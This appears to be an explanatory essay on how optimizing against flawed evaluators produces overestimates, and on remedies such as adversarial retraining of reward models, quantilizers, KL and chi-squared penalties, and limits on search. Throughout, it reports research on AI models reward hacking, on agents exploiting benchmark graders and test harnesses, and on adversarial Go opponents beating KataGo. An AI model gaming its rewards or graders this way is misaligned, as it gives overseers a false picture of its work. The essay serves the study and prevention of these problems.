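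The critics sent their argument to the refugee researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with estimates based on real outcomes. In the original data, 33.7% of refugees had found work, and the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave an estimated gain of 14.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 28.8). A combined method, which corrects the model's predictions with the outcomes of matched refugees, gave an estimate of 9.6 points (−4.5 to 23.6).

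Across ten versions of the analysis, every estimate that used real outcomes was positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and most were statistically significant. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided false gains by pulling predictions towards the average, which understated the differences between cities.

These results are fairly good evidence of a real gain, but its size is very uncertain. Narrowing the interval around 14.2 from about ±15 points to ±3 would take roughly 24 times as many refugees. The simulation is consistent with these results. It shows that a model can predict a large gain where none exists, so the model's prediction alone was weak evidence.

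### Choosing a policy that can be tested

Before their February paper, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin proposed choosing a policy with its later test in mind. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), they consider both a policy's expected gain and its expected z-score, which is the estimated gain divided by its standard error. A higher z-score makes the policy more likely to pass a significance test on outcomes not used to choose it.

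A policy that differs greatly from past practice is hard to test on past cases, because few of them match what it would do. Suppose an agency sent 2% of a certain group to one city. If a new policy sends the whole group there, each past case sent there gets a weight of 50, and the other 98% get no weight. If the new policy raises the share only to 4%, each past case sent there gets a weight of 2, and the others still count almost fully.

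Bastani and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to past practice and makes a small change that the analyst can be confident in. Any policy with a higher expected gain has a lower expected z-score. Under somewhat unusual conditions, the z-score of the policy with the highest expected gain shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows. In simulations, their method found policies with confirmable gains where ordinary optimization failed.

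The method still relies on a model to predict each policy's gain and the variance of its outcomes, so errors in the model can lead to a poor choice of policy. Inverse probability weighting on separate outcomes can expose that choice as poor, whereas a second model might have the same errors.

### Retraining on discovered errors

When a check exposes a flaw, developers can try to repair the evaluator. In adversarial training, they search for options that the evaluator overrates, label them as bad and retrain it with those labels.

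Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search for overrated answers by training a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. For three leading reward models, human judges agreed that 79% to 100% of these answers were overrated. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

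To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to its training data, each as the losing answer in a comparison. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. The whole process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

However, this search depends on the two reward models disagreeing, so it can miss answers that both overrate. The reward model may therefore still have flaws even though the attack stopped working.

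A later experiment found new flaws after a similar repair. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. A language model trained against it developed repetitive habits, such as starting about 60% of its replies with "Okay". To repair the reward model, the researchers added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. In each new comparison, a reply with at least one known bad habit lost to a reply without any.

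Retraining hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on test data, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. When Baldo and colleagues trained a language model against the retrained reward model, the quality of the counselling again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, and most of the bad habits were new.

The choice of training data may partly explain this. The winning reply in each new comparison had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the comparisons could correct the known habits but contained little independent evidence about other mistakes.

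Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the reward throughout training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent replies and could add a rule against one recurring flaw. A judge subtracted half a point for each rule that a reply broke. With the rules, quality on a counselling benchmark peaked at 3.92, compared with 3.69 without them, and averaged 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39. The language model that wrote the rules also graded the benchmark, but a different grader ranked the two methods in the same order.

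Repeated labelling by the true standard can repair more of the error. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a large reward model as the standard and much smaller ones as proxies. In each of four rounds, the large model compared new answers from the current language model, and they retrained the proxy on these comparisons. Long training pushed the large model's scores for the answers below zero in the first round, but the scores stayed positive by the fourth.

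The best approach kept all the old comparisons and restarted the language model from its original state in each round. Models that continued from an over-trained state often failed to recover. Most methods improved little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimization remained. Wolf and colleagues could label as many answers as they liked with the standard itself, whereas human labels cost money and contain errors.

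### Repaired Go programs against new opponents

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defences by training new opponents against the repaired programs. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions with loops. For the second, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which it practised against the latest opponent, and the opponent then learned to beat the improved program. For the third, they built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer.

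Practice protected KataGo well against attacks it had already met. After training on loop positions, it never lost to the opponent that Wang and colleagues had developed. In the nine-round version, it soon learned to win more than 95% of games against each opponent it practised against. New opponents were much more successful:

| Defence | New opponent's strategy | Program's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
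|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on loop positions, 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on loop positions, 2024 version | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of practice | Loop around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of practice | Long loop | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of practice | Long loop | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different neural network | Loop on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

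The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. The opponent with the long loop won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original opponent against the original program. But the long-loop opponent still won most games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% as much computing power as training the repaired program.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the old trap. A human can avoid all of these variations in much the same way, but KataGo had not learned a general rule about loops. The exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo unnecessarily let the opponent capture two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevented it from capturing one stone back. This revived a group of the opponent's stones that had looked dead.

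Defending against a known attack took fairly little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence. The researchers think a Go program might become fully robust if it could practise against enough different attacks, which would require finding them with much less computing power.

### Does the supply of flaws run out?

The error can be repaired if the strength of the search is fixed. In the running example, the best of 10,000 ordinary options scores about 5.4 on average, so a flaw that scores 4 hardly ever wins and needs no repair. Someone who keeps checking the winners and repairing the flaws they reveal will soon remove the common flaws that score high enough to win.

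Rare flaws can survive this process. A flaw that affects one option in a million appears in 1% of searches through 10,000 options, but in 63% of searches through a million. An evaluator that seems repaired may therefore fail again when the search covers more options.

Repairs can also be too narrow. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated systems of rules, including ones for credit cards and drug patents, and patched the loopholes the models found. Over 100 rounds in five such systems, the models kept finding more loopholes. Many later exploits used the same mechanism as earlier ones but complied with the wording of the patches, much as the new Go opponents varied the shape of the loop.

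*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes an adversary that attacked rubrics, the lists of criteria that AI judges use to grade answers. The researchers first repaired the rubrics for 2,796 tasks on which the adversary had won. This raised the share of these tasks on which the honest answer ranked first from 0.1% to 33%, but the adversary's answer still did at least as well on most of them. At a later stage, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases after a first repair, and a second repair then addressed these exploits.

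Programs that grade AI agents can be easier to secure. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that patching these programs nearly always stopped the original exploit. For four carefully designed benchmarks, up to three rounds of attack and repair removed most of the remaining exploits. The benchmarks that stayed secure isolated the agent well from the grader and scored its output by fixed rules. Others, including the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, were still highly vulnerable after a round of patches.

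A well-isolated program gives an agent only a few ways to influence its score, and developers can close them one by one. A reward model has to score any text a language model might write, so it is much harder to know whether developers have closed every way to exploit it.

### What outside evidence adds and costs

Checking against actual results can expose errors that all the available evaluators share. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an attempt to repair software tests that accepted faulty programs. An AI judge rated seven new tests as able to block the exploits, but when the researchers ran the tests, only one of the seven repairs worked.

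Running tests isn't a complete check either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model with two checks. The developers ran the tests in a separate environment that the model could not tamper with, then had an AI judge look for cheating in the programs that passed. Programs that the judge identified as cheats earned no reward. Tests can leave out cases and a judge can misread code, so a cheat that passes one check may still fail the other.

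Mathematics allows a stricter check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so persuasive wording has no effect. But the formal statement might differ from what the mathematician meant, and a model could then earn full reward by proving something easier, so someone still has to compare the two. Many tasks outside mathematics have no exact statement to check.

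Real outcomes are often slow and expensive to collect. Resettlement agencies record employment after 90 days and can observe each refugee's outcome in only one city. In counselling, Baldo and colleagues' training runs produced 512 replies at each of 200 steps, or about 100,000 in total. If a psychologist needed five minutes per reply, checking them all would take about 8,500 hours, and checking 1% would take about 85 hours.

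A few checks can be enough to find the flaw if they are made on winners. In the running example with K = 10,000, 63% of winners have the flaw, so someone who measures the true value of ten winners has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it. Someone who measures 10,000 randomly chosen options has a 37% chance of missing it. With 25 winners, the tester can also estimate the average gap between score and true value, which is about 10.5, with a standard error of about 1.2.

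Even exact game results could not correct KataGo's mistake about loops of stones, because its practice games rarely contained them. The choice of which options to check therefore matters. Checks on the winning options also have to continue, because retraining the evaluator or strengthening the search changes which options win.

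## Do acceptance thresholds and limits on search help?

Even if new flaws keep turning up after every repair, a chooser can reduce the damage by searching less hard for high scores. The simplest way is satisficing, which means accepting any option whose estimated value meets a threshold. A shopper who satisfices buys the first kettle with at least four stars, even if another has five.

Satisficing still produces overestimates. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation of uncertain prospects chosen because their estimates exceed some positive threshold. If an option has true value V and its estimate is V + e, where e is unbiased noise, the option passes a threshold t when e is greater than t − V. The noise averages zero over all evaluations, so it averages at least zero over those in which it is high enough for the option to pass. This holds even when there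 is only one option.

Marks considers this curse more general than the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse. When noise is independent, this curse implies the optimizer's curse, because the winning option has passed a threshold set by the runner-up's score.

In the version of the running example without flaws, someone who draws options at random and accepts the first one scoring above 3 needs 59 draws on average. The accepted option scores 3.5 on average and is worth half of that, a shortfall of 1.75. Taking the best of 59 options gives an average shortfall of 1.64, so accepting the first option above the threshold leads to slightly more disappointment.

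### Thresholds under blind and directed search

With the flaws included, one option in 10,000 scores 10 but is worth −5. The result of drawing blindly then depends heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Draws needed on average | Share of accepted options that are flaws | Average true value of accepted options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 0.6% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3,300 | 33% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 10,000 | 99.6% | −5.0 |

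Raising the threshold from 3 to 7 excludes nearly all the ordinary options but none of the flaws. A threshold of 3 works because the chooser stops early, usually before drawing a flaw. Its chance of ending with a flaw is 0.6%, the same as for best-of-59.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result for an agent that sees false rewards in a share c of the states it can visit. The agent explores at random until it has seen every state, then picks a random state whose displayed reward passes a threshold. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a threshold of 1 − √c gives the best guarantee. Suppose 1% of the states display false rewards and the true rewards are spread evenly over the range. The threshold is then 0.9, and about a tenth of all states have true rewards above it. Even if every false reward passes the threshold, at most about a tenth of the passing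 states have false rewards, so the average true reward of the passing states is at least about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The protection disappears when the search uses the scores to find options. Suppose someone draws 10,000 options, sorts them from highest score to lowest and accepts the first one above 3. The top option always passes, so the threshold doesn't affect the choice, and 63% of the time that option is a flaw.

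A search that learns from earlier scores can have the same effect without sorting. If it proposes flaws once in a hundred tries instead of once in 10,000, they make up 37% of the options that score above 3, and at once in ten tries they make up 87%. The verifiers in the training experiments also worked as thresholds, since they could only accept or reject, but models trained against the "python" rule still collapsed.

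Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI agent that has to paint one car pink and may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. An ordinary plan with a pot of paint passes, but so does an extreme plan that uses vast resources to raise the chance to 99.999999%. The agent could also pass by building a second agent that maximizes the chance of success. The threshold permits a mild plan without requiring one, so whether the agent acts mildly depends on how it comes up with plans.

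### Quantilizers

Accepting the first blind draw above 3 is equivalent to drawing at random from the top 1.7% of options. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed the quantilizer, which makes the random draw part of the rule. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

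This rule limits harm even if the estimates miss the harm completely. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer takes an action in the top fraction with probability γ(a)/q and never takes any other. Its probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, so

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of actions drawn from the base distribution. If people acting normally cause some kind of accident once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes it at most once in 10,000.

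In the running example, the flaws are all among the highest scores, so the quantilizer makes them exactly 1/q times as common, until q is so small that they fill the whole top fraction.

| Top fraction q | Share of choices that are flaws | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −5.0 |

These figures stay the same whether the quantilizer ranks a million options or a trillion. Best-of-K has a similar guarantee, since the chance that K draws include a given option is at most K times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore picks flaws at most 1% of the time, like the 1% quantilizer, but its expected true value is slightly lower, at 1.7. But with best-of-K, adding more draws weakens the guarantee.

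According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. Arbital explains this with an imaginary adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as the average under the base stays tolerable. If an agent always takes a single action that is rare in the base, the adversary can put all the harm on that action. Choosing at random from the whole top 1% prevents this.

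The limit also applies to good actions. If the base distribution produces a brilliant solution once in a million actions, the 1% quantilizer produces it at most once in 10,000 attempts. If the running example had no flaws, best-of-10,000 would achieve 2.7, while the 1% quantilizer would achieve only 1.9.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base is. If the base causes a disaster once in a thousand actions, a 1% quantilizer may cause one in every ten. The proof also covers only hidden harms, so if ordinary behaviour has hidden benefits that high-scoring actions lack, the quantilizer can lose them.

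Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of one in a thousand. Sampling from the base distribution would cause the disaster once in a million times, but a 1% quantilizer might take each action a tenth of the time and cause the disaster once in a hundred. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* therefore extends quantilization to whole policies for a series of decisions, again assuming that the unknown cost is small on average under a reference distribution.

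### Penalties for leaving a base model

RLHF usually limits search by subtracting a penalty from the score when the trained model moves away from a base model, such as the model before this stage of training. If the base gives an answer x with probability π₀(x) and the trained model gives it with probability π(x), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL = Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)].

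The ratio in brackets is how many times more likely the answer has become, and KL is the average of this ratio's logarithm over the trained model's answers. The 1% quantilizer makes each answer it can give 100 times more likely, so its KL is log 100, or about 4.6. The KL for best-of-K is log K − 1 + 1/K. The d in Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization is the square root of the KL.

A quantilizer limits the ratio of new to base probability for every answer, whereas a KL penalty limits only the average log of that ratio. Training with the penalty maximizes the average score minus β × KL, where β sets the penalty's strength. The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(U/β), where U is the answer's score, and then normalizes. A flawed answer that scores 10 therefore gets a far larger multiplier than a good answer that scores 4.

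In the running example, suppose β is just large enough to keep KL at 4.6. The optimal policy under that penalty gives flawed answers 52% of the time, and its expected true value is −2.1. The 1% quantilizer has the same KL, but it gives flawed answers only 1% of the time and has an expected true value of 1.8. Even with the best possible β, the KL penalty yields an expected true value of only about 0.45, because a penalty strong enough to make flawed answers rare also limits how often the policy gives good ones.

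### When the penalty is enough

Kwa and colleagues proved that whether a KL penalty works depends on how rare large errors are. Their first theorem covers heavy-tailed scores, where the chance of a score above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, policies can achieve arbitrarily high average scores with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof makes a few enormous scores more likely. To raise the average by about c, it gives scores above t a total probability of c/t. The KL of this change is at most about

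(c/t) × log(1/p),

where p is the original chance of a score above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) eventually grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least about 10 to the average, for a KL of 0.15. A policy can gain as much for a KL of only 0.0003 by giving scores above a million a probability of one in 100,000, because larger scores can raise the average by the same amount while occurring less often.

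With normal scores, this trick requires more KL as the scores get larger. Making 1% of answers score above 100 standard deviations would take a KL of 50 and raise the average by only about one standard deviation. The second theorem is that when scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as KL does. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ√(2 × KL).

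The third theorem applies the first to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and are scored on the finished text. Together, these results imply that if true value is light-tailed but errors make the score heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous average score while staying almost identical to the base model. Its true value is then no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

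By the fourth theorem, if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The normal case shows why. Since U = V + error, the multiplier exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(error/β). Because true value and error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect how strongly the policy favours high true values.

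The first three theorems do not require independence, but the fourth does. As with selection by a cutoff, light tails alone are not enough, because the options with the largest errors may also be the worst.

Kwa and colleagues found no sign of an easy exploit in two open reward models. For one, based on Pythia 1.4B, the scores of 30,000 random token strings were roughly normally distributed. For the other, Starling 7B-alpha, the results on random strings were ambiguous, but the scores of a language model's own answers looked normally distributed.

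They also searched directly for strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the base model's answers, but the base model's chance of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using this string 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and result in a KL divergence of more than 13 from the base model. They could not try every string, so a better search might find an exploit that requires less KL divergence.

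The theorems show that a policy can have low KL and worthless high scores, but not that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, both the score and the KL are more likely to keep growing. They consider a fixed limit on KL more dangerous. Once the average score is high, a model can gain more from making its exploits more extreme than from improving its other answers, and those answers may get worse to keep the KL within the limit.

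A maximum score rules out catastrophic Goodhart. In the running example, suppose every option scoring above 3 earns a reward of 1 and every other option earns 0. The best policy under a KL penalty then multiplies the probability of every passing option by the same factor, so flaws make up 0.6% of the passing options it chooses, the same share as with blind draws. In practice, training may stop before reaching this policy and favour whichever passing options it found first.

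Capping scores can also cause problems. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Making best-of-K safe at any K

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far best-of-K can fall short of some better policy. They assume that true rewards and scores both lie between 0 and R. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

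R × C × log(R/ε)/K + ε√K,

once K is large enough. Here ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on the base model's answers. C measures how much likelier the better policy makes its own answers than the base does. For a policy that draws at random from the best 1% of answers, C is 100.

The first term shrinks as K grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-K can make an answer with a large error up to K times as likely to be chosen. The average squared error of the chosen answers can therefore reach Kε², whose square root is ε√K. With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this term is 0.1 at K = 100. At K = 10,000 it is 1, the full width of the scale, so the guarantee no longer rules out any outcome.

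Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-K gets worse at this rate. In the worst case, even the ideal K leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method leaves one proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, before constant factors.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, chooses an answer x with probability

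π₀(x) × max(0, (U(x) − λ)/β),

where λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below λ have no chance. Above λ, the multiplier grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially, so no answer becomes more than R/β times likelier. This rule is the exact solution when the penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the squares of the probability ratios and so punishes extreme ratios much more than KL does.

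The running example has no maximum score, but the rule still works there if λ is modest. The table compares the rule with the other limits on search.

| Rule | Share of choices that are flaws | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 1% | 1.7 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 1% | 1.8 |
| KL penalty, KL = 4.6 | 52% | −2.1 |
| Chi-squared penalty, λ = 2.5 | 3% | 1.5 |
| Chi-squared penalty, λ = 5 | 87% | −4.0 |

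For any fixed β, drawing more candidates cannot raise the chi-squared rule's shortfall above a guaranteed limit. With the right β, this limit is proportional to ε√C, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. Choosing that β requires knowing ε and C, which people can only estimate in practice. The true value can still decline from an early peak, but not below the guaranteed level.

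In an experiment on grade-school mathematics problems, increasing K in best-of-K first raised accuracy and then lowered it. With inference-time pessimism, the score stopped rising beyond a certain K and accuracy did not fall.

### A base that only imitates a trusted person

All these limits measure distance from a base model, so they offer little protection if the base model can't be trusted. A base model is usually a predictor trained on human writing, and it assigns some probability to things that the people it imitates would never do.

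Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how much it can matter whether a limit is measured from a trusted person or from a model that imitates them. Suppose the person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. A model that matches the imitator has a KL of zero from it but an infinite KL from the person. A 1% quantilizer based on the imitator could take the action half the time.

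The problem is worst in new situations, where a good imitator can't rule out a behaviour just because it hasn't seen it. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator assigns noticeable probability to any behaviour with a short description. Suppose the imitator assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the rule "once something new happens, do whatever earns the most reward". A model that follows this rule has a total KL from the imitator of at most log 1,000,000, or about 14, over its whole lifetime, which is tiny per decision when spread over thousands of decisions.

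More training data makes familiar situations more common, but it helps very little because simple new events keep occurring, just as self-driving cars keep meeting unfamiliar road conditions. In Cohen and colleagues' theory, the KL limit needed to prevent such behaviour can therefore rise only extremely slowly as the amount of data grows.

These proofs concern an ideal imitator that no one can build. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a penalty for diverging from a real predictor, Mixtral-8x7B, and found that the trained model exploited simple behaviours that Mixtral had failed to rule out. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. To fix this, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but no one has a practical version to test yet.

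### Could an agent limit its own search?

Outside limits might be unnecessary if a capable agent would avoid dangerous searches by itself. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues for this in the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. An agent that rates every possible plan and picks the highest-rated one will eventually consider plans that fool its own judgement. If it understands this, it can predict that such a search would serve its goals badly, and plan differently.

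Turner says he usually considers at most three plans for anything he does. He argues that most of the work is deciding what to think about, and that a sensible person doesn't look for ideas that would manipulate them. In his view, an agent goes wrong when its goal is a high rating. An agent that wants a high rating for diamond-making has a reason to look for plans that trick it into expecting many diamonds, but an agent that wants to make diamonds does not.

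A commenter replies that people limit their search in this way and still get scammed, join cults and invent dangerous ideologies. Turner answers that in most of these cases, other people designed the ideas to win converts. The commenter thinks many harmful ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and adds that an AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as a society does, and so run into as many dangerous ideas. Turner accepts that such ideas may be more common than he had thought, but maintains that an agent trying to avoid them is much safer than one rewarded for finding them.

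The commenter also expects an AI that searches for the highest-rated plan to beat a more restrained rival with the same resources. Turner expects the opposite, because the unrestrained AI would waste effort stopping its search from exploiting errors in its judgement.

Yudkowsky had already raised a more basic objection in his writing on Goodhart's curse. Someone has to define mild search, and if the definition has a loophole, a strong optimizer may find it. For instance, a rule against thinking too hard might let an agent build a second agent to do the thinking. According to Arbital, people could delegate in the same way, since building a powerful AI may one day take less effort than doing the work themselves. A quantilizer is less exposed to this problem because it rarely delegates to a maximizer if such actions are rare in its base distribution.

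Turner can reply that this objection assumes an agent that wants to escape the limit, while his agent wants to keep it. But even a well-intentioned agent has to recognize where its judgement fails. KataGo's value network predicted a near-certain win in many of the positions it misjudged, so a rule to avoid uncertain positions would not have kept it out of those positions.

An overall limit on search can help even when the agent can't tell which options are flawed. In the running example, an agent that stops at about 300 draws does well. But it needs a rough idea of how common flaws are, because the best limit depends on that. If one option in a million were flawed, the best number of draws would be about 20,000.
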